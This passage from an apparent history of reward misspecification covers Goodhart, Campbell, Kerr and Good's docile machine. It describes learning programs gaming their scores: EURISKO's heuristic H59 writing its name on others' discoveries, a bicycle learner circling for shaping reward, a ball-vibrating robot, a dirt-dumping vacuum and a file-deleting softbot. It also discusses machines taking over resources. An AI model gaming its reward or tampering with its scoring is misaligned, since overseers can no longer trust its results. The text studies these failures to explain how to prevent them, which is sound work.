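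A bilingual critic would have rejected the first untranslated page. The scorer did not penalise such output, presumably because the people whose ratings it imitates had rarely seen a translator leave text untranslated. Liu and colleagues added a score for how well the words of the source and the translation match up, and gave −25 to any output in the wrong language. But copying words from the source raises the matching score, which can lead a model to mix two languages, and their language detector did not reliably detect the mixture. They added another tool to find and mask the mixed passages. Their finished model outperformed LLaMAX, one of the strongest open multilingual models, by a large margin. However, each repair, like a fail-safe device, guards against a fault somebody had already recognised.

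Attia and Fikri (2026), in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, used the back-translation test as the reward. Their model translates an English sentence into a language such as Wolof or Dyula and back, and its reward is higher when the returned sentence shares more sequences of characters with the original. This removes two of Wiener's safeguards. The same model translates in both directions, so it could pass by using any private code that it can decode, and a formula judges the result instead of a person who knows English.

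Attia and Fikri checked whether the translations themselves had improved by comparing them with reference translations that were not used in training. The smaller of their two models improved from 18.0 to 22.5 out of 100 in Dyula and from 20.7 to 24.0 in Wolof, and both models improved in all six languages tested. Because the intermediate text could still be nonsense despite these gains, they also had a separate language model rate its fluency. The ratings rose after training in five of the six languages and fell slightly in Bhojpuri. These measures, which were separate from the reward, showed that the proxy had worked over a short course of training.

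*RIVAL* lists defences against reward hacking that include auditing the data, setting trip-wires that prompt somebody to intervene, and bringing people back into the loop. The last would restore Wiener's arrangement, but a critic's approval is a stated purpose too, and Wiener did not consider what a machine might learn from a critic's blind spots. If a critic never checks the numbers in a translation, for example, the machine could learn that numbers do not matter.

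## Superior machines and gamed measures, 1965 to 1984

Wiener died in March 1964. Over the next twenty years, mathematicians and AI researchers discussed how to control machines more intelligent than people, while economists, psychologists and management scholars studied what happens when people are paid or judged by numbers. The two discussions rarely overlapped, although Wiener's war game had involved both a powerful machine and a bad score.

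### Good's docile machine

The British statistician I. J. Good was a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, predicted an "explosion" once people built a machine good enough to design a better one. People would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. The outcome might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race. Good thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

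That aim does not define service. A servant can do what people tell him to do, what they want, or what is good for them. If a man who is trying to quit smoking asks for a cigarette, these three standards lead to different actions.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones. People would then never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction.

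In Wiener's account, people could stay safe either by giving the machine the right purpose or by keeping the ability to interfere in time. Good relied on the first in 1959 and on the second in 1965. A docile machine could have a rather poor purpose and do little harm, as long as it honestly told people how to stop it. But its owners would need this advice only if they could not work out how to control the machine themselves, and then they would struggle to tell good advice from bad. They would have to make the machine docile before it became more intelligent than they were.

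Docility would also have to survive every redesign. If, for illustration, each machine had a 99 per cent chance of passing it on to the machine it designs, the chance of it lasting through 50 generations would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. Good did not claim to know how the later machines would work. He expected the first to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which his theory of the brain would only partly explain, and wrote of its successors, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He nevertheless began the paper by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

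### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni, 1972

Good's friend Donald Michie, another Bletchley codebreaker, ran a department of machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh. He included Good's paper in the readings for a meeting on the social implications of machine intelligence research, held at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como from 11 to 15 June 1972. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives.

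Ten men took part. Besides Michie, there were the AI researchers John McCarthy, Cordell Green, Daniel Bobrow and John Alan Robinson, and the computer scientist Peter Landin. Robert Taylor came from Xerox, Peter Will from IBM and Takayasu Ito from Mitsubishi Electric. Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, attended as a "lay assessor". (A later history has McCarthy refusing to go, but Powell found that he was there as an expert speaker.)

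Green's outline of the discussion lists what they feared. People might lose their freedom by handing decisions to machines, or lose control because they could not understand complex systems. Machine intelligence might help "political megalomaniacs", or turn democracies into tyrannies by giving them new means of detection, persuasion and coercion. Countries might compete ruthlessly to develop it. Autonomous networks that controlled cities might disregard human values.

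Most of these fears concern misuse, and the list does not include misstated purposes, even under another name. The fear about city networks comes closest, since a network could disregard human values because nobody had included them in its goal, like the machine that disconnects the complaints line. But the phrase fits a badly built network equally well. The fear of losing control through lack of understanding is close to Wiener's argument about interference, though his 1960 article was not among Michie's readings.

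The proposed remedies were also mostly about understanding and access. The group suggested more research on programs that understand other programs, and state control of access to large databases. McCarthy said it was too early to speculate, but expected AI to help people understand the consequences of different policies much better. This would help somebody like Wiener's bottle-maker, but would be less useful to planners who had never thought to ask how a policy would affect something they cared about.

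The group signed a conclusion that computing would have increasingly important social consequences, but that the field needed more time to develop. Powell considers the claim that it was too early disingenuous, because the participants had speculated freely for days. She links their caution partly to money. Michie had first planned a meeting about threats alone, but by the time it took place, the agenda had grown to include benefits, and he knew that an official review by the mathematician James Lighthill was likely to divert funds from his work. The timing supports her explanation, though she leaves open how far money and how far faith in AI influenced each participant. Michie tried to hold a second conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but failed each time for lack of funds and participants.

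### Kerr, Goodhart and Campbell

Writers on measurement could draw on institutions' long experience of scoring people. In "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" (1975), the management scholar Steven Kerr collected cases of organisations that reward one behaviour while hoping for another. In one case, an American insurance company wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately, and judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Patients complained if they were paid too little but usually kept quiet if they were paid too much. The clerks often could not tell from the doctor's statement which of two operations he had performed, and writing to ask would have hurt their record for paying claims within two days. New clerks soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

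Suppose a clerk has 100 doubtful claims, half for an operation that the policy covers up to $200 and half for one it covers up to $300.

| What the clerk does | Complaints | Paid within two days | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $200 on every claim | 50 | 100 | $0 |
| Pays $300 on every claim | 0 | 100 | $5,000 |
| Writes to every doctor first | 0 | 0 | $0 |

The second clerk has a perfect record and costs the company $5,000. A learning machine scored the same way would find his rule by trial and error, without a colleague to teach it. The problem arises because the measure misses overpayments but not underpayments. If patients had complained about half of the errors in each direction, the clerk would have gained nothing by leaning towards overpayment.

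Kerr blamed such schemes partly on a fascination with "objective" criteria. He also thought some were hypocritical, because the people in charge wanted the behaviour they rewarded and only claimed to want something else. In those cases V matches their U, as it does for the mayor who is happy with a silent complaints line.

Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in a 1975 paper for a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Economists had used figures from the 1960s to estimate how much money people and firms would hold at different incomes and interest rates. The Bank hoped to use these estimates to control the amount of money by changing interest rates. But in 1971 the authorities freed the banks to compete for deposits, and the amount of money then grew far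 faster than the estimates implied. When interest rates rose, banks now paid more on deposits as well, so customers had less reason to move their money elsewhere. The better-known version of Goodhart's remark, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

The banks were not trying to deceive anyone, which makes this case especially relevant to machines. A city that checks its complaint count against the state of its roads is using records from years when nobody was trying hard to reduce complaints. The city cannot tell from those records how the two will be related once a machine is searching for the lowest count. But Goodhart wrote only that regularities tend to collapse, and some hold up for a while, as the back-translation score did in Attia and Fikri's experiment.

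In "Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change" (1976), a paper on how governments evaluate social programmes, the psychologist Donald Campbell stated what people now call Campbell's law: the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, schools in Texarkana hired contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and paid the contractors according to how much each pupil's test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions that would be on the final test.

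This did two kinds of damage. The scores stopped showing what the children knew, and the children spent lessons memorising answers when they could have been learning the subject. The first problem also arises when a machine has trained on its test questions, so developers need questions it has never seen. These don't solve the second problem, because they reveal that training was wasted only after it has happened.

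The contractors knew they were cheating, and some of Kerr's clerks presumably disliked wasting the company's money. Managers can appeal to such misgivings in people but not in a machine, which lacks even the "questioning glance" that Wiener wrote of.

### How a heuristic took credit in EURISKO

Within AI, the clearest early case of a program gaming its own measure came from Douglas Lenat at Stanford University. His 1983 paper *EURISKO* describes a program that looks for new concepts and for new *heuristics*, or rules of thumb for finding more. He tried it on mathematics, circuit design and Traveller, a science-fiction war game whose players design fleets on a budget of a trillion credits.

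EURISKO simulated battles, changed its fleets, and kept what won. It was very good at finding holes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Its fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, won the 1981 national tournament, where most entrants brought about 20 large ships with huge guns.

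In the final, Lenat pointed out to his opponent that if EURISKO was losing, it could leave one practically unhittable ship in the front line, repair all the others behind it, and start the battle again. The opponent surrendered. The organisers then banned repairs, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a different fleet that exploited the new rules. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that Lenat withdrew after the organisers told him they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983.

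Lenat wanted to win the tournament, so he did not mind that the program had found loopholes and learned little about real naval design. He thought its lack of common sense helped, because it started with few assumptions about what a good fleet looks like. The organisers had wanted the kind of fleets they expected, so the program's ships defeated their purpose.

Lenat's program EURISKO also exploited rules that Lenat himself had written. It stored each concept as a record with labelled slots. One slot held the concept's Worth, a number from 0 to 1000, and another named the person or heuristic that had created it. Heuristics were concepts too, so they had the same slots, and a heuristic could examine and change any record, including those of other heuristics.

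1. A heuristic ran and produced a new concept or conjecture, and EURISKO recorded that heuristic as its creator.
2. EURISKO raised or lowered the Worth of the new item as it proved useful or useless.
3. A heuristic gained Worth if its name was on successful items.
4. Other things being equal, EURISKO preferred to run heuristics with higher Worth.

The surviving printout of one run, in *Starting EURISKO* (Lenat, 1981), shows this bookkeeping. A task to find examples of perfect squares is labeled "CreditTo H7" because the heuristic H7 had suggested it.

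One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited and looked into what made it so good. They found that it had discovered nothing and had added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a new conjecture with high Worth appeared. In Johnson's slightly different account, H59 also discovered nothing, but it went through the new concepts, picked those with the highest Worth, and put its name in their creator slots.

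The advantage is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose that each discoverer on record gains one hundredth of a conjecture's Worth.

| Conjecture | Worth | Heuristic that found it | Discoverers on record after H59 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 800 | A | A and H59 |
| Second | 700 | B | B and H59 |
| Third | 200 | C | C |

A gains 8, B gains 7 and C gains 2, while H59 gains 15. H59 gains more than any heuristic that did the work because it can attach itself to the other heuristics' successes and avoid their failures. Here V is a heuristic's Worth and U is its contribution to finding useful things. Samuel had foreseen a flaw of this kind in 1959, but H59 appeared in a running program.

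H59 raised its Worth without any plan to do so. EURISKO produced many heuristics by altering old ones, and one that happened to write its own name in the right place would gain Worth and run more often. Later writers called this kind of behavior wireheading and treated it as a problem in designing an AI's goals. Some present systems also tamper with their scoring.

Interference with the scoring was hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and could have changed any safeguard Lenat wrote into it. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. This was a constraint in Wiener's 1954 sense. It protected the scoring from interference but did not correct errors in the scoring rules. The loopholes in Traveller were errors of that kind, since EURISKO won within rules it could not alter.

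It also helped that Lenat reviewed the results after every 12 hours or so of running time, deleting heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he understood and liked. H59 attracted attention because its score was so high. If it had assigned itself credit for only one discovery in ten, it might have seemed moderately useful and stayed in the program much longer.

The story rests on a paragraph by Lenat and on Johnson's retelling a year later. Researchers may now be able to check it, because White_Flame reports finding the program's files in Stanford's public archives in November 2023 (*Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*).

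### Minsky on servants and genies

Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, returned to the old tales in *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (1984). In the novel, computer users control a vast network through spells and icons without understanding the machinery underneath. Minsky predicted that programmers would stop writing out procedures step by step. They would instead express their intentions through gestures and examples, and enormous programs that understood these intentions would write the code.

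Minsky saw serious risks in this. One comes from letting servants, programmed or not, choose the means to a goal. The more methods they can choose from, the more accidents their master is exposed to, and he may not learn that they have misread his goals until it is too late to turn back. Minsky cited Faust, the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw as examples. The pothole machine became dangerous in this way once it controlled the telephones.

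Another risk is self-deception, which comes first in the book and second in the separate version that Minsky dated 1 October 1984. Minsky wrote that nobody has pure and unmixed wishes, though people like to think that they know what they want and merely have trouble expressing it. If he was right, U itself may be unsettled, which is a more basic problem than a bad copy of U. A man may want better roads but no roadworks outside his house, and not decide which matters more until the crew arrives. Until then, even a machine that understood him perfectly might have no definite purpose to pursue.

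Minsky's "ultimate risk" was that people would design programs that make themselves more powerful by learning and modifying themselves. People would be tempted to do this both to gain power and to avoid the effort of working out what they wanted. He suggested that anyone given three wishes would first ask the genie to tell them what they wanted most. The slightest accident of careless design could lead such powerful machines to put their own goals ahead of people's. His examples all came from fiction, including HAL, the computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001*, and Jack Williamson's robots, which protect people from themselves. He did not mention EURISKO here, although it was a self-modifying program and Lenat had described H59 the year before.

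### The Riemann hypothesis example

Writers on AI risk often credit Minsky with a more striking example, in which someone asks a very capable machine to settle the Riemann hypothesis. This unproved conjecture from 1859 bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. More computing power would improve the machine's chances, so it takes over the Earth's resources to build computers.

The example does not appear in Minsky's afterword of October 1984. Its usual printed source is the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which says that Minsky "once suggested" it but gives no date, place or publication. Some references cite the second edition, from 2003, but this seems to be a mistake, because the sentence begins with "Similarly" and follows a remark about a 2008 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. The third edition, published around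 the end of 2009, therefore appears to be the earliest printed source that can be identified with any confidence. An earlier attribution may exist, and Minsky may well have told the story in a talk or in conversation. The idea agrees with what he wrote in 1984, but this does not prove that he was its author.

Unlike H59 and the insurance clerks, the machine in this example doesn't cheat. If it succeeds, its proof is correct. Its stated purpose is exact, and mathematicians do want it achieved. But like Mr White when he wished for two hundred pounds, they haven't said what they would refuse to sacrifice for it.

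## Learning programs that exploited their reward, 1994 to 2000

H59 took credit for other heuristics' discoveries inside a program that could rewrite itself, which was rare at the time. In the 1990s, researchers found that much simpler learning programs also raised their scores in ways nobody had intended. Several of these programs used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a number after each step, and gradually comes to favour the actions that lead to the highest total. The rule that produces the numbers is the *reward function*.

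The method suits tasks that nobody knows how to program. As Randløv (1998) explained in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), the trainer need not know the right action in any situation and only has to specify which states are good and which to avoid. Someone who knows only the rules of chess could in principle train a chess program by rewarding wins and punishing losses. Randløv considered this an enormous practical advantage. But specifying the good states means stating a purpose, and a trainer can get that wrong, as her own work with a simulated bicycle soon showed.

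### Sims's creatures

Karl Sims of the computer company Thinking Machines published the earliest of these cases in 1994. He bred virtual creatures in a simulated physical world. Each had a body of jointed blocks and a small control network that turned sensor readings into forces at the joints. Sims designed neither by hand. He typically kept a population of 300, tested each creature for perhaps ten seconds of simulated time, and gave it a fitness score. The best fifth survived and had offspring with random changes. After 50 to 100 generations he inspected the most successful creatures.

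Sims wanted the land creatures to walk and scored them on horizontal speed, but a creature can also reach a high speed by falling over. To rule this out, he ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, then began the test. He also built safeguards against unintended solutions into his other scores.

| Task | Basic score | Guard |
|---|---|---|
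| Swimming | Speed of the centre of mass | He used the greatest distance from the start, so circling earned little, and gave more weight to speed late in the test, so one push at the beginning was not enough |
| Walking | Horizontal speed | He let each creature collapse before the test |
| Jumping | Height above the ground | He measured the creature's lowest part, so being tall earned nothing |

Sims did not record which safeguards he thought of beforehand and which he added after a creature had exploited a loophole. He took a similar precaution in *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition* (Sims, 1994), where pairs of creatures competed for control of a cube. Taller creatures had to start further back so that they could not win by toppling onto it.

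Some of the other creatures exploited an error in how the simulation handled momentum, which a better score would not have fixed. In certain runs they grew limbs like paddles and moved by hitting themselves. Speed would have been a reasonable measure of locomotion with correct physics. Sims had assumed that nothing could move by hitting itself, but the program did not enforce this. He warned that evolving creatures will "inevitably" find and exploit any bug that leaks energy, even a rounding error, and called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator. His web page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* mentions video outtakes with "unexpected methods of cheating". Others who rebuilt the system on ordinary PCs ran into the limits of commercial physics software, and *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, a 2001 review, describes the pitfalls.

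Sims could be amused because he looked at the winners himself, and anyone can see within seconds that a creature is falling over instead of walking. This gave him a check on U that did not depend on the score.

### The bicycle and the soccer robot

Randløv and the physicist Preben Alstrøm, at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. At each moment the program received the angle of the handlebars, the tilt of the bicycle and how fast each was changing, and it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. In the balancing task, the only reward signal was a penalty for falling. In the first 151 attempts of one run, its longest ride was 7 metres. According to Randløv, it fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

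Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, then required the program to ride to a goal as well. A reward given only on arrival teaches a beginner nothing, because a beginner never reaches the goal. They therefore added a *shaping reward*, an extra reward that guides a learner towards the goal before it can get there. The term comes from animal training, where a trainer who wants a pigeon to turn round first rewards a slight turn of the head.

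In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. If the goal is far off, a circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle about 60 metres nearer and then takes it 60 metres back. The program therefore collected reward on every lap without ending up any nearer the goal.

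The reward may not fully explain the circling. Randløv and Alstrøm noted that circles of a certain size are also very stable for a bicycle, so a rider that has barely learned to balance might circle anyway. *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* (Cook, 2004) notes that a reinforcement learning program still could not ride in a straight line after 1,700 practice rides. The case is good evidence that circling earned reward, but weaker evidence that the reward alone caused the circling. After Randløv and Alstrøm redesigned the reward, the program learned to reach the goal.

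When Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) retold the story in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, they wrote that the bicycle rode in "tiny circles" near its starting point, although the original circles were 40 to 100 metres across. Their explanation, that there was no penalty for riding away from the goal, agrees with the original.

Ng and colleagues describe a soccer robot that they attribute to David Andre and Astro Teller. Possession matters in soccer, so the designers rewarded the robot for touching the ball. It learned to stay beside the ball and "vibrate", touching it as often as it could. A robot that touched the ball ten times a second would collect 600 rewards in a minute, while one that took the ball upfield and scored might collect a handful. This case is less well documented than the others because their account is short and second-hand, and gives no figures.

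Such behaviour still occurs. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by learning systems, many of them exploits of this kind.

### A bonus that no loop can collect twice

In both the bicycle and soccer robot cases, the original purpose was sound, to arrive or to win, but an added bonus undermined it. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, describes the usual practice of training a program on a modified reward and then using it on the original task "with varying results". In that paper, Ng and colleagues worked out which bonuses are always safe.

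Their answer resembles height on a hillside. A walker who gains a point for each metre he climbs and loses one for each metre he descends ends every round trip with nothing, whichever path he takes. Let Φ (phi), called the *potential*, give a number to each state, as height gives a number to each point on the hill. When the learner moves from state s to state s′, it receives the ordinary reward R plus the shaping reward

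F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discount γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives n steps later is multiplied by γⁿ, so if γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps later counts as 8.1.

Suppose the learner passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its total shaping reward, with the discount included, is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

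The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. So does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on down the line. After n steps only two terms remain:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first of these shrinks towards zero as the learner continues. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the learner started. Mathematicians call a sum that collapses in this way *telescoping*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the learner's action in every state. The shaping reward adds the same amount to every policy's total from a given start, so the policy that was best under R alone is still best under R + F. This also holds when outcomes are random, because the sum collapses on every possible path and therefore also on average.

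A short loop shows how potential-based shaping differs from the bicycle's first bonus. The rider starts at distance 10 from the goal, goes to distance 8 and returns to distance 10. One scheme gives a reward of +1 for each step closer and nothing for a step away. The other uses the potential Φ = −distance with γ = 1.

| Step | Pays only for progress | Uses the potential |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 9 | +1 | (−9) − (−10) = +1 |
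| 9 to 8 | +1 | (−8) − (−9) = +1 |
| 8 to 9 | 0 | (−9) − (−8) = −1 |
| 9 to 10 | 0 | (−10) − (−9) = −1 |
| Whole lap | **2** | **0** |

Suppose reaching the goal is worth another 10 points and ends the ride. Under the scheme that rewards only progress, a rider who goes straight to the goal gets 20 points in total. A rider who circles has 22 after eleven laps and can continue for as long as the simulation runs. Under the potential-based scheme, the direct rider still gets 20, but the circling rider gets nothing from circling.

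The same approach would work for the robot. Its designers could set Φ to 1 when the robot is touching the ball and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, the robot would gain a point when it reached the ball and lose that point when it stopped touching the ball, so it would gain nothing by vibrating.

Under this rule, a rider gains no advantage by sitting still, even though each idle step earns points. If γ is 0.9 and the rider stays at distance 10, each step earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 point. Added up over time with the discount, these points total 10, exactly the shaping reward for riding to the goal. The two choices therefore differ only in the reward for arriving.

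If γ is 1 and the ride can end in different states, the leftover term Φ(sₙ) does not vanish by itself, so the designer has to give every final state the same potential, normally zero. A bicycle that falls at distance 8 must then receive 0 − (−8) = 8 points of shaping reward as it hits the ground. It already received 2 points for moving from distance 10 to distance 8, so its shaping rewards total 10, the same as if it had reached the goal. If the designer leaves out the final 8 points, the rider has a reason to crash close to the goal instead of far from it.

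### In what sense the potential is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If F does not have this form, then for some transition probabilities and some original reward R, no policy that is best under R + F is best under R. A designer who wants a guarantee without knowing the task or how the world responds to the learner's actions therefore needs this form. Other bonuses can still be harmless in particular cases. For example, the bonus for progress does no harm on a one-way lane where the rider can neither stop nor turn back, because the rider cannot go round again.

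When γ is 1, the reason is easy to see. A bonus that pays more than zero on some loop will tempt the learner round that loop whenever the original reward is small enough. If a loop pays less than zero, the designer has put a toll on a route that the best policy might need to use repeatedly. So F has to add up to zero on every loop. Now choose a home state and define Φ(s) as the total of F along some route from home to s. Another route to s must give the same total, since a learner could take either one out and return by the same third route, and both round trips have to come to zero. The bonus for any single step is then the difference in Φ between its two ends. (This assumes that the learner can get from any state to any other.)

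Ng and colleagues tested whether safe bonuses sped up learning on a ten-by-ten grid. The learner had to cross from one corner to the opposite one, lost a point at each step, and moved in its chosen direction about 80 per cent of the time. It therefore needed roughly 1.25 steps for each square of distance, so they set Φ to −1.25 times the distance to the goal. The learner found good routes much sooner than one without shaping. It was still much faster than the unshaped learner when they halved Φ, although this made Φ a poor estimate of the number of steps left.

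Many learners keep a table of guesses about how much reward will follow each action in each state, and correct the guesses as they go. Wiewiora's later paper, *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that adding the potential to a learner's starting guesses leads to the same corrections throughout as giving it the shaping reward. The bonus is therefore equivalent to an initial guess about which states are promising. A wrong guess may slow the learner down, but experience can correct it, whereas the original bicycle program kept collecting its bonus however much experience it had.

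### The vacuum cleaner, and a reward that is wrong from the start

The theorem preserves R, including any mistakes in how R represents what people want. It prevents the shaping reward from pulling the learner away from V, but it has no bearing on the distance between V and U. Good shaping would therefore even help the road machine find the plug of the complaints line sooner.

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook by Russell and Norvig, has a well-known example of a reward that is wrong from the start. A designer scores a vacuum cleaner on how much dirt it picks up during an eight-hour shift, so the machine cleans the floor, dumps the dirt, and cleans it up again. This version first appears in the main text of the second edition (2003). Russell and Norvig had already warned in a footnote to the first edition (1995) that "some clever agent" would bring in a load of dirt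 each morning and quickly clean it up.

Suppose a room holds 2 kilograms of dirt, and the machine needs half an hour to collect it and half an hour to spread it out again. A machine that collects the dirt once scores 2 and then has nothing to do for seven and a half hours. One that repeatedly dumps the dirt and collects it again can score 16. As with the bicycle, the machine gains by going in a loop because it gets a reward in one direction and no penalty in the other. But the reward here is R itself, so adding a potential to it would leave dumping as the best policy.

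Russell and Norvig recommend scoring the state people want, a clean floor, instead of the behaviour the designer expects to produce it. A designer could set Φ = −(kilograms of dirt on the floor) and γ = 1, then replace R with the change in Φ. The machine would then lose 2 points each time it dumped 2 kilograms. In this case, using potentials repairs the purpose, but only because the designer has noticed that R was wrong and discarded it. According to the 1995 footnote, people choose bad measures because it is easier to weigh the dirt collected than to determine how clean a floor is.

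### Conditions nobody thought to state

A machine scored only on how clean a floor is might pour the dirt down a drain or lock the family out of the room, because the score omits these harms. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington addressed this kind of omission in "The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)" (1994). They were building *softbots*, programs that carried out a user's requests by issuing commands on computers and networks. They took their title from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose robots must not harm people even when ordered to.

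In one of their examples, a user tells a softbot to bring disk use below 90 per cent. The softbot succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents without copying them to tape. The user could have added "and do not delete anything important without a backup", but would then have to add it to every later request, along with a condition for everything else that might go wrong.

Weld and Etzioni therefore separated such conditions from the goal and defined two kinds.

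- **dont-disturb(C)** forbids any action by the softbot that makes the condition C false where it was true.
- **restore(C)** lets the softbot upset C along the way but asks it to put C right before it finishes, if it can do so and still achieve its goal.

Suppose every document starts on the disk, and the planner must not disturb the condition that each document is on the disk or on a tape. Deleting an uncopied document would violate this condition, so the planner rejects that step. It can copy the document to tape before deleting it, or free the space in some other way. If it finds no plan that leaves the condition undisturbed, it refuses the request. The softbot may violate a restore condition to achieve its goal, but should make it true again afterwards if possible. For example, it can unpack a file to read it, and should then try to pack it again.

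The conditions apply only to the softbot's own actions. It need not make C true if C was already false, and it need not stop a user from deleting his own files. Asimov's robots also had to prevent harm that would result from their inaction. Weld and Etzioni left out that requirement, which makes their softbot less protective but also keeps it from interfering with its owner.

Their scheme has an advantage over a better-worded goal, because people write a condition once and it applies to every later goal. A city that had forbidden its machines to disturb the telephone system would have protected the complaints line without foreseeing the pothole trick. But somebody still has to think of telephones, and anything missing from both the goal and the list of conditions remains unprotected. Forbidding all changes would not work, because a softbot that must leave every file as it found it cannot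 free any space. Weld and Etzioni posed the formal definition of harm as an open question and offered these two primitives as a start.

### Inferring the reward from behaviour

If people cannot write down what they want, a machine might work it out by watching them. Russell proposed this problem, called *inverse reinforcement learning*, in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng gave the first general methods for it in "Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2000). The task is to find a reward that would explain good behaviour, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the designer supplies the reward and the program finds the behaviour.

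Ng and Russell gave driving as an example. Most drivers can drive well, but few could say how many points to give a smooth ride compared with a minute saved. They also argued that learning the reward is more useful than learning the driver's movements, because a program can use the reward to work out new movements when the road changes and the copied ones no longer work.

Their basic condition requires that the person could not do better by departing from what he does. Suppose there are finitely many states, and call the person's chosen action in each state a₁. Let P₁ be the table of probabilities for moving between states when he takes a₁, and Pₐ the same table for some other action a. The list R gives the reward in each state, and I is the identity matrix. His behaviour is best under R exactly when, for every other action a,

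(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state.

The part (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward he can expect from each state if he carries on as usual. Multiplying it by P₁ − Pₐ compares the reward he can expect after his own action with the reward he can expect after action a. The condition therefore means that taking a once and then returning to his habits never leaves him better off.

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies this condition, since it gives 0 ≥ 0. Under that reward, driving carefully is no better for the driver than driving into a wall. Usually infinitely many other rewards satisfy the condition too. Ng and Russell chose among them by preferring rewards under which departures from the observed behaviour do much worse, and rewards that are zero in most states. On a five-by-five grid where the true reward was 1 in a single corner square, this method recovered a reward close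 to the true one. Both preferences are assumptions about what rewards people probably have. They suit a grid with one rewarded square, but nobody has shown that human wishes are so sparse.

The ambiguity matters when circumstances change. Suppose a woman walks each morning to a corner that has a bakery and a newsagent. She may go for the bread, the newspaper or both, and her walk looks the same in each case. A machine that has observed only her walk can still take her to the corner. If the newsagent moves across town, the machine cannot determine where she wants to go, and more recordings of the old walk will not help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) analysed this problem in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, for demonstrations and for people's choices between two courses of action. They showed that several rewards often fit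 the data equally well, even with unlimited data.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. The shaping theorem shows that R and R + F always have the same best policy, so watching a perfectly rational person cannot reveal which of them she has. A machine that guesses R + F when the truth is R will still choose equally good actions, even if the streets change, because a potential cancels along any route. *Inverse RL*, a set of lecture notes, points out that potentials cover all the additions that preserve the best policy only if the world's transitions could have been anything. In one fixed town, many other additions also preserve it, including the difference between a reward for bread and a reward for newspapers. The machine would learn more from watching the woman in a town where the two shops are on different streets.

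Even then it has to assume something about how well she chooses, or it will repeat the mistake of Russell's machine, which inferred that a losing chess player wanted to lose.

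## The goal system of Creating Friendly AI (2001)

In Ng and Russell's method, the machine learns what a person wants by watching him, but it cannot ask him questions. A year later, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, proposed an AI that would ask questions, treat the answers as evidence, and expect some of them to be wrong.

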